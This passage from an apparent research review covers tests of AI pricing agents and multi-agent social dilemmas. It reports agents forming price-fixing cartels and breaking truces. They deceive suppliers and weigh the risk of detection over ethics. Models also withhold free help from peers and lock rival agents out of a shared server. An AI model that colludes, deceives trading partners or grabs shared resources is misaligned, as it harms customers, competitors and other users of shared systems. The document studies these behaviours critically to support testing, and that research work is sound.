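These samples are small. If the two models in the 12-run simulations were equally likely to form cartels, chance would produce a gap as wide as 9 to 4 about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to propose a deal. Andon Labs found that this did not account for the whole difference, because the share of emails that were about coordination was also more than twice as high for Fable 5.

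The September result of no collusion in four games is encouraging, but a 95 per cent confidence interval for the frequency of collusion extends to about 49 per cent. The models were not honest in general either, since all three deceived their suppliers.

An agreement doesn't always keep prices high. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in a test with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes and then broke 11 truces. GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These counts don't measure how much each model colludes, because an agent has to join a truce before it can break one, and customers gain when it breaks one.

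Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes how one truce in this test failed. Drinks cost the sellers $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. It then charged $2.14. Arena customers nearly always choose the cheapest option, so undercutting the others by one cent could win it almost all the sales. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for a penalty. Management never intervened in disputes, so the agents could enforce their agreement only through their own prices.

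It is uncertain how well these simulations predict behaviour with real customers. Andon Labs notes that Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation, which may have made price-fixing seem harmless. When it declined to collude, its reasons seemed to be more about the risk of being caught than about ethics. In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization".

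### Pricing agents in real markets

Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's marketplace Xianyu among the companies that use generative AI for pricing. They also cite research by Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), who found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster. None of this is evidence that language-model agents have raised prices together in a real market. The research covers all kinds of AI pricing, and markups could also grow faster because firms know their customers better, without any effect on how the firms compete.

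Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their simple market leaves out many complications of real ones. For example, many commercial pricing tools let sellers set a minimum and maximum price, which limits how far an agent can move prices. On the other hand, competing sellers may buy the same ready-made pricing assistant, with the same model and prompt, and unknowingly recreate the conditions of the experiments.

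In a speech in May 2026, Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice said that a company has no serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. Asking the model is not enough to gain that understanding. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller into collusion. The reply was that it would not, although their GPT-4 agents had already kept prices well above the competitive level.

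## Testing markets in which the agents differ

Nearly all the pricing tests described so far put copies of one agent in a market. Real competitors may choose models from different providers or give them different goals or data, so a test with identical agents may not predict their prices.

One theoretical argument is that differences between agents lower prices. To keep prices high, sellers who can't communicate have to settle on the same high price independently and predict how the others will react to a price cut. Copies of one model can do both more easily because they tend to favour the same prices and react in the same way.

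Sellers don't need to be alike to keep prices high if one tends to raise its price and the others tend to follow. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, notes that quite different strategies can keep prices high, and that people who warn about identical algorithms give little detailed support for the idea that sharing an algorithm makes collusion more likely. Brown and MacKay, cited in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), found that prices can rise when sellers differ in how often they change them. But Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, found that Q-learning programs collude less when they update their prices at different times, especially if they ignore past prices.

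Lee cites field evidence from Assad and colleagues, who found that margins at German petrol stations rose where both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not where only one did. The study compares using pricing software with not using it, so it doesn't show what happens when two firms adopt different kinds.

### Patience and data

Keppo and colleagues paired DeepSeek agents in the two-seller logit market and changed one feature of the pair at a time. In the standard pair, both agents had a discount factor of 0.95 and saw each other's past prices.

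| Pair | Average price | Above competitive price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% | 0.91 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 0.49 |
| Only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.36 |
| One larger model, one smaller | 1.78 | 21% | 0.87 |

The last column assumes that both sellers charge the average price. This column is useful because the monopoly price is only 31 per cent above the competitive price, so a 10 per cent rise is larger than it seems.

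In Keppo and colleagues' model, one impatient seller is enough to end the collusion, so the impatient agent should have brought prices back to the competitive level of 1.47. In a typical run, however, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60.

Most of this gap can arise without any threat. Suppose the short-sighted seller always responds to the patient seller's price with the price that earns it the most in the current round. When the patient seller raises its price, the short-sighted seller raises its own a little too. The patient seller then earns the most by charging about 1.64, while the short-sighted seller charges about 1.55. The average price is then 8 per cent above the competitive level.

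For the pair with unequal data, the model's explanation is that a seller can safely cut its price if its rival can't see the cut, and the agents' behaviour fits this. In a typical run, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices settled on 1.60. The better-informed agent tried 1.65, got no response and ended at 1.55, close to its best single-round reply of 1.53. The outcome therefore depended heavily on the price the less-informed agent happened to settle on.

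These results show that prices fall when one member of a collusive pair becomes impatient or loses data. Keppo and colleagues also conclude that diversity in patience itself disrupts coordination, but their figures don't support this. Two patient agents averaged 1.80, two short-sighted ones 1.47, and the mixed pair 1.62, which is close to the midpoint. The test of data access lacks a comparison with a pair in which neither agent sees the other's prices.

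They also ran GPT-5-mini five times per condition. Patient pairs set prices 57 per cent above the competitive level, compared with 36 per cent for pairs with mixed patience and 42 per cent for pairs with unequal data. But the patient pairs' average price of 2.31 is well above the monopoly price, and increases beyond the monopoly price reduce profit. If both sellers charge the average price, the collusion index is 0.14 for the patient pairs and 0.96 for those with mixed patience. The difference in patience lowered prices and probably raised the sellers' profits.

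### Model size and type of algorithm

A difference in size hardly lowered prices. Keppo and colleagues paired two DeepSeek models, one with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 14 billion. Prices ended 21 per cent above the competitive level and took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. Both models learned to reason from the same larger DeepSeek model, so they are probably more alike than models from two providers.

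Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as a leader that held a steady price while the smaller one experimented and then followed, but this label is debatable. In the run they describe, the smaller model charged an average of 1.89 before round 345, compared with the larger model's 1.82. Once the smaller model had settled at 1.80 to 1.85, the larger one undercut it at 1.75 and made more money. At prices of 1.75 and 1.80, the larger model earns 34.3 per round and the smaller one earns 30.0.

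Replacing one agent with a Q-learning program had a larger effect. The researchers first trained two such programs against each other, then paired one with a DeepSeek agent. The program jumped between prices, and the agent tried to hold a steady price but eventually cut it. No pair met the convergence criterion within 1,000 rounds. The final price was 2 per cent above the competitive level when the program had stopped learning and 8 per cent above it when the program kept learning.

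Keppo and colleagues' criterion measures only whether the sellers' prices are close together, so their conclusion that the mismatch prevents collusion entirely is too strong. Even though the 8 per cent counts only the cheaper seller, it is also higher than the 7 per cent in the unequal-data market.

A language model and a simple program can push prices up together. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent with a program that raises its price one step after a sale and lowers it one step after a round without sales. From round 3, the agent charged the same price as the program. The two shared the customers, so the program made a sale every round and kept raising its price. By round 21, both were charging the most that customers would pay. This was a single run, but it shows that different algorithms don't necessarily compete.

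### The number of sellers

Each additional seller makes undercutting more tempting, since there are more customers to take from rivals. Keppo and colleagues tested markets with two to five patient DeepSeek agents:

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Agents' price | Reported rise | Rise above own competitive price | Lowest δ for monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.39 |
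| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.62 |

The reported figures use the two-seller competitive price throughout.

Three agents reached the monopoly price of 2.00, though that is also a round number and so an obvious focal point. Four agents settled at a much lower price after 542 rounds. Five never met the criterion for settling. Their lowest price in round 1,000 was 1.51, so their average was probably higher.

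The last column suggests that the larger groups had trouble coordinating, rather than too strong a temptation to cheat. With a discount factor of 0.95, even five sellers could sustain the monopoly price by threatening a permanent return to competition. The agents' written reasons also suggest a coordination problem. Agents in the three-seller market wrote about staying in line with the others, while those in the five-seller market wrote about uncertainty and the fear that a rival would undercut them.

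Other experiments show that five sellers are not always enough to restore competition. In Deshpande and Jacobson's quantity game, five GPT-4 firms each earned at least their equilibrium profit in three experiments. Bichler and colleagues ran one market with three identical agents and one with four. The three agents repeatedly raised prices and undercut each other, while the four all charged the highest possible price from round 74 on. One run of each market is too few to show how a fourth seller generally affects prices, but the results show that adding one doesn't guarantee lower prices.

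### Models from different providers

Lee kept the prompt and data the same and changed only the models, running the four-seller market 20 times with each of 11 combinations. Four combinations used a single model, six had two agents from each of two models, and one had all four models. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash, the cheapest from each provider, with reasoning off or at its minimum. We can therefore infer little from the results about the providers' stronger models.

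| Market | Collusion index | Average of its models' own markets | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | – | 19 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | – | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | – | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
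| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

Claude markets captured 79 per cent of the possible gain from collusion, Gemini markets 72 per cent, DeepSeek markets 24 per cent and GPT markets none. In 14 of 20 runs, the GPT agents' prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, so their lack of gain was not a sign of competition.

Mixing models did not lower prices in general. The average index was 0.31 in the mixed markets and 0.40 in the single-model markets, a difference that chance could easily produce. All three pairings with Gemini had a higher index than the average of their models' own markets, while the pairings of Claude with DeepSeek and with GPT had a lower one. None of the seven differences is significant on Lee's main test after correction for seven comparisons. The fall in the four-model market is the most convincing,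 because it was nearly the same in both batches of runs and passes a second test.

*Institutional AI* also found no general effect in a quantity game with two firms and no enforcement of competition rules. On a scale from 0 to 4 for how far the firms divided the market, pairs using the same model averaged 2.98 and pairs using models from different providers averaged 3.22.

### Who sets the price and who profits

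Opening prices explain much of the pattern in Lee's markets. Gemini agents always opened at 3.00 and Claude agents always at 2.50. DeepSeek agents opened at 2.74 on average and GPT agents at 1.87. Prices usually fell over the first 30 rounds or so, and then the Gemini and Claude agents almost stopped changing theirs. Markets with Gemini agents started at higher prices and tended to settle at higher prices. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, prices ended at 3.00, so high that each firm earned less than half its competitive profit.

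When Gemini and DeepSeek agents shared a market, the Gemini agents kept the price high, but the DeepSeek agents gained more from it. The Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents 1.79. That small difference gave the DeepSeek agents a collusion index of 0.87 and the Gemini agents only 0.59. The economic theory of price leadership predicts this result, because the leader loses some sales by setting a high price, while the followers charge slightly less and sell more.

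Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order in the four-model market, except that Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. GPT agents did badly because they reacted late, so their prices were often too high just after a rival's cut and too low just after a rise.

The leaders rarely retaliated. After round 30, Gemini agents answered a new undercut by cutting their own prices 22 per cent of the time, and Claude agents 18 per cent. At the average prices above, cutting its price to about 1.50 would have raised a Gemini agent's profit by nearly half for one round. Neither this possible gain nor punishment seems to have influenced these agents much. Their markets are collusive in the broad sense, but perhaps not under Harrington's definition, which requires punishment. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*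 (2026) warns that prices alone can't show whether rivals would punish a cut.

### Why some markets never settle

Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT agents settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without them. According to Lee, GPT agents keep moving a little towards their rivals' prices, the other agents treat each move as a signal and respond, and the GPT agents then move again. Two GPT agents in a market of four were enough to prevent almost every run from settling.

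The measure itself explains some of this, because it allows price changes in only five of the last 50 rounds. After round 30, GPT agents changed their prices in 23 per cent of rounds, which is 11 or 12 times in 50. A market with one such agent would normally fail the test even if no other seller changed its price. Two such agents acting independently would produce changes in about 20 of the 50 rounds. The markets that paired GPT with Gemini and with Claude had changes in 16 and 19 rounds. A tester who wants to show that instability spreads should count the other sellers' price changes separately.

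### One model with different information

Bichler and colleagues compared two versions of an agent built on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash:

- The raw-history agent saw a list of past rounds, including its rival's prices, and chose one price every round.
- The summary agent saw how each price had performed for it, but not its rival's prices. It gave a probability for each of 21 prices, and the software drew from these for the next 25 or 50 rounds.

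In the market with identical products, pairs of raw-history agents kept prices so high that customers received only 15 per cent of the total gains from trade. Pairs of summary agents ended up pricing close to the competitive level, which left customers with 95 per cent.

In the logit market, hiding rivals' prices or summarising the history each had a much larger effect than changing the form of the answer. When the researchers changed only the output, from a price to a set of probabilities, prices stayed near the monopoly level. The complete summary agent had a price index of 0.13. A likely reason is that a list of rounds shows how a rival reacted to each price change, while a summary by price removes the order of events.

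The agents' notes are consistent with this. With raw histories and visible rival prices, 96 to 99 per cent of the notes discussed the rival, price wars or similar matters, whether or not the agent answered with probabilities. With summaries and hidden rival prices, 3 to 6 per cent did. These figures come from a keyword search, so they show what the agents wrote about, not why they chose their prices.

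### Anchor and harvest

When a raw-history agent and a summary agent shared a market, they behaved differently from how either kind behaved with a copy of itself. The summary agent in these runs could update every round, and in one run it could also see its rival's prices. After about 45 rounds, the raw-history agent kept its price at 0.36, the most that customers would pay. The summary agent matched that price two thirds of the time and otherwise charged one step less. Charging one step less reduced its profit per sale by 5 per cent but won it all the customers instead of half, so it earned about two thirds of the total profit.

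Bichler and colleagues call this anchor-and-harvest, because one agent holds up the price and the other profits from charging less. When they hid the rival's prices from the summary agent, the market went through cycles. The raw-history agent set a high price, lost customers, briefly cut its price to win them back, and then raised it again. Hiding the prices lowered the average price from 0.36 to 0.26, but it did not make the market competitive, and the summary agent still took 71 per cent of the profit.

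Each of these mixed markets ran only once, so the profit shares are only examples. In a similar market with GPT-5.6 Terra, two agents split the profit equally with reasoning off, but one took 96 per cent with reasoning on. This is another reason not to assume Lee's order of winners would hold for models that reason.

### A simple algorithm that imitates the agents

Bichler and colleagues also built a surrogate, a simple algorithm that imitates the summary agent. They call it downward-biased belief search. At each update it works as follows:

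1. For every price it has just used, it combines the latest profit, with a weight of 82 per cent, and its old estimate, with a weight of 18 per cent. It measures profit as a share of what a monopolist would earn.
2. It finds m, the price it used most often since the last update.
3. It gives each price k the score S = v − 0.018f − 0.096d. Here v is the profit estimate, f is a record of recent rounds without sales at that price, and d is the number of steps by which k is above m. For prices below m, d is zero.
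4. It gives each price a probability proportional to exp(S/0.049), then moves about 18 per cent of the total probability to the four prices just above m.
5. It mixes the result with its own recent prices, which receive a weight of 55 to 60 per cent.

The downward bias comes from d. If prices have the same v and f, a price one step above m gets about a seventh of the weight of m in step 4, before the extra upward exploration, and a price two steps above gets about a fiftieth. The algorithm therefore drifts down when it plays against a copy of itself, but it can still learn that higher prices sell when a rival's price is high.

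The researchers tested the surrogate in 70 simulated games that they had not used to fit it. Its final price differed from the real agent's by 0.020 on average, or about one and a half price steps. Simpler rules, such as always undercutting the rival's last price, missed by 0.033 to 0.074. For the next update, a forecast of no change was just as accurate overall as the surrogate, because the agent usually changed its price little. The surrogate was more accurate when the agent moved by at least one step.

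A tester could use the surrogate to try many combinations before paying for language-model calls. It would be misleading for raw-history agents because it doesn't reproduce their anchoring. Its settings also come from one model in one market, so it would need refitting for other models or markets.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between agents make collusion fragile, while Lee finds no such general effect. Their conclusions differ partly because they varied different things. Patience changes how much a seller gains by waiting, and access to data changes what the seller can react to, so theory predicts the direction of both effects. Changing the provider leaves payoffs and information the same but brings in an agent that behaves differently, for example by opening at a higher price or following price cuts more often. These differences in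 behaviour can move prices in either direction.

The studies also use different baselines. Keppo and colleagues compare a mixed pair with a highly collusive one, which is the right comparison for predicting what happens if one firm in such a market changes its agent. Lee compares a mixed market with the average of the single-model markets for the same models, which is better for judging whether the mixture itself matters. The effect of mixed patience on DeepSeek agents almost disappears by Lee's standard. But adding DeepSeek appears to reduce collusion substantially, from 0.79 to 0.33, when the baseline is the Claude-only market.

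### Which combinations to run

Four models can fill the four places in a market in 35 ways, of which Lee ran 11. If each model also comes with two kinds of history and two levels of patience, there are 3,876 possible markets. A tester who can run only a few should give priority to:

- The market that is most likely in practice, with its real number of sellers and the models, prompts and data that the firms would use.
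- A single-model market for each model, since the effect of mixing is impossible to calculate without these.
- The model that opens highest, together with the one that answers the fewest price cuts. Short runs can identify both. In Lee's data they are Gemini and Claude, which formed the most collusive market.
- A market in which only one of four sellers uses a different model, as would happen if one firm changed its supplier. Lee did not test this. The least stable model is a good choice for the fourth seller.
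- Three versions of the expected market in which all sellers see rivals' prices, only some do, and none do.
- The expected market with one seller fewer, as after a merger, using benchmarks recalculated for that number.

A test also needs enough runs. In Lee's markets, a standard deviation of 0.4 between runs is about the middle of the range for the collusion index. With that much variation, a tester needs about 40 runs of each market to reliably detect a difference of 0.25 between two markets. Five runs per market can reveal only very large differences. The most extreme average among many small samples is probably exaggerated, so a tester should repeat the most striking combinations with new runs before relying on them.

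## Testing how groups of agents treat shared resources

Sellers who refrain from undercutting each other gain at their customers' expense, whereas restraint in using a shared server or energy reserve helps everyone who depends on it. Each agent may still gain by taking more. This is called a social dilemma: each player gains by acting selfishly, but all lose if everyone does. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest example.

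The public-goods game extends the idea to larger groups. Each player has one token and either keeps it or puts it into a common pool. The organiser triples the pool and divides it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. In a group of n players, a contributor therefore gets back 3/n of a token for each one given:

| Group size | Return on own token | Effect of contributing |
|---|---|---|
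| 2 | 1.5 | gains 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | breaks even |
| 5 | 0.6 | loses 0.4 |

In every group, each player ends with 3 tokens if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does, but only the group of five faces a dilemma. In a pair, even a selfish agent would contribute, so a test with two agents would not measure restraint.

### Self-play, mixed play and selection

In self-play, every agent in the group is a copy of one model, so the test shows what happens when they all share that model's habits. Mixed play shows how a restrained agent fares among greedy ones. Neither test shows which agents people will keep using. If users switch to whichever agent earns the most, a greedy agent can spread even though it makes the group poorer.

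The replicator equation describes this kind of selection:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, fᵢ is that strategy's average payoff, and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population. Strategies that earn more than average spread, and those that earn less shrink. In the public-goods game with randomly formed groups, let x be the share of players who always contribute. The equation becomes

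dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3/n − 1)

so contributors spread in pairs, hold steady in threes and die out in fives. If 90 per cent contribute at first in groups of five, the share falls to 50 per cent after 5.5 units of time and to 10 per cent after 11. The average payoff falls from 2.8 to 2.0 and then to 1.2. Free-riders keep spreading because they always earn 0.4 more than contributors, even while everyone's payoff is falling.

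### Selection among hundreds of agents

Willis and colleagues, whose method has models write whole strategies as code, used all three kinds of test. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per game under collective instructions, with words such as "altruistic", and 512 under selfish ones. The strategies then played three games of 20 rounds:

- Public goods: the organiser doubles the pool instead of tripling it.
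- Collective risk: everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. A player who doesn't contribute keeps 1 more in either case.
- Common pool: each player takes a small or a large share of a stock that regrows. If all take the small share, half the stock remains and regrows completely. If all take the large share, nothing remains and the stock never recovers.

The researchers first mixed each model's own collective and selfish strategies in groups of 4 to 256. The instruction to be collective or selfish did not, by itself, predict a group's results well. In the public-goods game, all-selfish Gemini groups still did well, while all-selfish GPT groups earned nearly the lowest total possible. In the common-pool game, Gemini groups of four did well with any mixture, but even an all-collective Gemini group of 64 reached only half of the possible welfare.

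They then simulated selection among 512 users, each with a model and an instruction. After every generation of games, each user compared payoffs with one other user and copied that user's choice with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(other's payoff − own payoff)))

With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, this is 50 per cent for equal payoffs and 52.5 per cent if the other user earned 0.1 more. On average, this rule moves the population in the same direction as the replicator equation. The results after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs, were:

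| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare is 0 per cent at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100 per cent at the highest. In groups of 64, selfish strategies dominated all three games. The welfare score of 23 per cent for collective risk is no better than the 4 per cent for public goods, because a group of 64 in which nobody contributes to the collective-risk game still scores 24 per cent. The worst outcome in that game is to fall one contributor short of the target.

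Agents in large groups also have a stronger incentive to act selfishly, because the payoffs change with group size. In the public-goods game, a contributor gets back half a token for each token contributed in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. In the common pool, a player who always takes the large share while everyone else holds back gains about 15 per cent over 20 rounds in a group of four, and about 97 per cent in a group of 64. The study therefore doesn't show that group size itself makes agents more selfish. An experimenter could test that by raising the multiplier along with the group size, so that a contributor always gets back half a token. The original rules may be more realistic for predicting what happens on a real shared service, because one user among many usually bears little of the damage.

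Selection here also assumes that users see each other's payoffs and switch freely. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of the direction of competitive pressure, not as a forecast.

### Resources that regrow

In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a shared renewable resource. A group can fail because the resource can't meet its needs or because the group uses the resource badly. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues calculated benchmarks that separate these two causes.

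The energy reserve regrows fastest when it is half full, like a fishery. Suppose a reserve holds up to 100 units and regrows each round by 0.4 × S × (1 − S/100), where S is the amount left. Regrowth peaks at 10 units when S is 50. If users take 12 units per round, the reserve must shrink, and once it falls below 50, each further loss also slows regrowth.

In the experiment, four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 each managed an electricity user with its own battery and some solar-like daytime surplus. Each agent had instructions to keep its own supply running. Agents could cut their demand, but they could not communicate or see each other's withdrawals from the shared reserve. When total demand was no higher than the reserve's peak regrowth, all three models preserved it. When demand was 10 or 20 per cent higher, all three overdrew it. At 20 per cent, requests over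 the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times peak regrowth, about equal to the agents' total demand, and the reserve fell below the level at which it regrows fastest within five to seven rounds.

The researchers calculated how a single planner and four purely self-interested users would manage the reserve. With a discount factor of 0.95, both preserved it. The self-interested users depleted it only if they gave later rounds even less weight. So self-interest alone does not explain why the agents depleted the reserve, which reduced their own later supply. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare the agents to impatient optimisers. That comparison fits how the reserve changed, but the agents did not necessarily reason that way.

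More recent models have the same difficulty. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in two games on a grid. Five agents played five trials of up to 400 steps each and had to discover some of the rules. Each agent played for its own score and couldn't send messages.

In the first game, apples grow only if someone cleans a river. Guo and colleagues measured how widely a team shared the work by

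effective number of cleaners = 1/Σsᵢ²

where sᵢ is agent i's share of the cleaning. If one agent does 60 per cent and the other four do 10 per cent each, the result is 2.5. This number fell over the trials for nearly every model. A fall can simply mean that agents have specialised, so the total amount of cleaning matters too. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning and earning a lot, which looks like specialisation. Teams of GPT-6 Sol cleaned less and earned less in later trials, which looks like free-riding.

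In the second game, eaten apples grow back only if others remain nearby. Every team ate all the apples before the trial ended. The orchard resets for the next trial, so eating the last apples in the final steps would do no harm, and when the apples run out is more informative than whether they do. Most teams ran out early. Claude Opus 5.5 teams made the apples last much longer, but from the third trial on they held back less, and they wrote in their notes that rivals would take whatever they left.

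The results changed when a team had one agent from each of five models. The Claude agent kept cleaning the river while two of the others almost stopped. The team did well, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In the orchard, the Claude agent stopped waiting for apples to regrow, and the team stripped the trees as fast as teams without it. One agent could clean the river for the whole team but couldn't stop the other four from eating the apples. Each model played only three episodes per game, so small differences between models are unreliable.

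### Do more capable agents do better together?

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, finds that the effect of making agents more intelligent depends on how scarce the shared resource is. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for one to six of them. Each agent used a very small model, with 124 to 410 million parameters, to predict the next round's demand. Johnson then added features one at a time: different models, learning from rewards, and a tendency to form groups.

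When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, the more elaborate populations overloaded the resource more often than the simplest one. With more room, the elaborate populations brought overload close to zero. Group formation helped when room was scarce, cutting overload by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for two agents, but did slight harm when room was plentiful.

The title overstates what the experiment shows. None of the added features is a more intelligent model, and separate software formed the groups. The simplest population contains no language model. Its agents toss a coin weighted so that average demand equals capacity, whereas the others have to rely on predictions. Johnson also reports that when the resource had room for only one agent, some agents won 84 per cent of rounds while the system overloaded 91.5 per cent of the time. But an agent also wins by staying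 away from an overloaded resource, so most of those wins gave it no access.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested larger commercial models, with four agents sharing a system that had room for two. Large models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and small ones such as GPT-3.5 in 53.8 per cent. Agents that each decided by tossing a fair coin would overload it in 31.25 per cent.

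The coin toss is a good benchmark for an operator who wants to avoid overload, but the prompt told agents to maximise their own payoff. Under these rules, an agent gains by going if at most one of the other three goes, and by staying away only if all three go. In the equilibrium where all four follow the same strategy, each goes about 65 per cent of the time and the system overloads in 57 per cent of rounds. The small models were close to this, while the large ones still did worse, possibly because their choices are more strongly correlated.

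The comparison of sizes is also uncertain because Mori and Johnson varied personalities and other settings between runs. Personality alone had a larger effect. In groups of three large models with room for one, overload ranged from 25 per cent when all were cautious to 89 per cent when all were optimists.

Greater capability does not always hurt, since Claude Opus 5.5 was both the highest-scoring and the most restrained model in the tests by Guo and colleagues. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, suggests a way to decide what to improve. In Han's experiments, better rules for sharing and recording information helped when the group was failing at those tasks, but lost their advantage when a stronger model could do the same work by itself.

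### When agents withhold free help

Failure to cooperate is easier to recognise when agents lose nothing by cooperating. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that required pieces of information held by the others. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. The prompt told all agents to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that requests all the information it needs, answers every request and submits finished work completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

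To find out why models fell short, the researchers automated either the requests or the replies. These results, for five of the eight models, are percentages of the program's output:

| Model | Normal | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
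| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 performed almost perfectly when software answered every request, so it understood the task. It did badly when it had to answer requests itself. Of the entries in its private reasoning, 39 per cent contained explicit talk of withholding or bargaining, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to help is weaker. It answered 95 per cent of requests in the normal game, but its output fell by two thirds when software made the requests. Unwillingness would have reduced its output in the normal game too. The large number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it.

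The question in the title also remains open. The correlation between general capability and output was 0.16, but with eight models the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The study shows that capable models can fail to cooperate, but it does not establish that capability makes them less cooperative. The models date from 2025, so newer ones need their own tests.

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output, bringing it to about half of the program's. Spelling out the procedure (request, send, submit) doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Hiding the other agents' earnings helped some models but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15 per cent. The best remedy therefore depends on why a model falls short, and automating each side first helps to identify the reason.

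### Crowding and conflict on shared computers

Anthropic's job-queue experiment is an ordinary dilemma in which asking more often helps an agent only if the others don't do the same. The agents started programs that each asked for a slot 30 times per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job. Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have accepted, so we can't calculate how much capacity the agents wasted. A tester should first measure how many jobs the system can accept, for example with a program that gives each agent a turn.

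Similar crowding has happened outside the laboratory. Willis and colleagues cite AI companies' web crawlers, which competed to download training data from small code-hosting sites and took some of them offline.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible tasks on one server and ran 120 episodes per model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, but one agent had first locked the others out in some of these. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or in deadlock.

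### Who observes whom

An operator who can't change the agents or their payoffs may still be able to choose what the agents see. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, tested this with ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model. All agents saw a summary of the group's last result. Adding any of the 90 possible links let one agent also see another's past actions, but not its payoffs.

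The researchers first varied the number of links, then fixed it at 40 and compared four arrangements of those links. The table gives the group's total payoff in three games over 20 rounds, with later rounds discounted. In the threshold game, the project pays only after total contributions reach a target. In the congestion game, a bar is worth visiting only if fewer than seven of the ten agents go.

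| Observation network | Public goods | Threshold public goods | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 9,299 | 3,628 | 192 |
| 40 links, a few agents with many | 8,870 | 3,567 | 163 |
| 40 links, the same number for each agent | 8,761 | 3,135 | 124 |
| 40 links, well mixed | 8,032 | 3,425 | 151 |
| 40 links, two clusters joined by a bridge | 6,189 | 3,110 | 110 |
| All 90 links | 5,514 | 2,793 | 125 |

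Welfare in these games fell when agents could observe more of the other agents. The public-goods totals imply that agents contributed about 66 per cent of the maximum with no links between them and 29 per cent with every possible link. Records of individual choices show that agents moved towards the choices they observed, so low contributions could spread. In two other games, where imitation helps the group, more links raised welfare.

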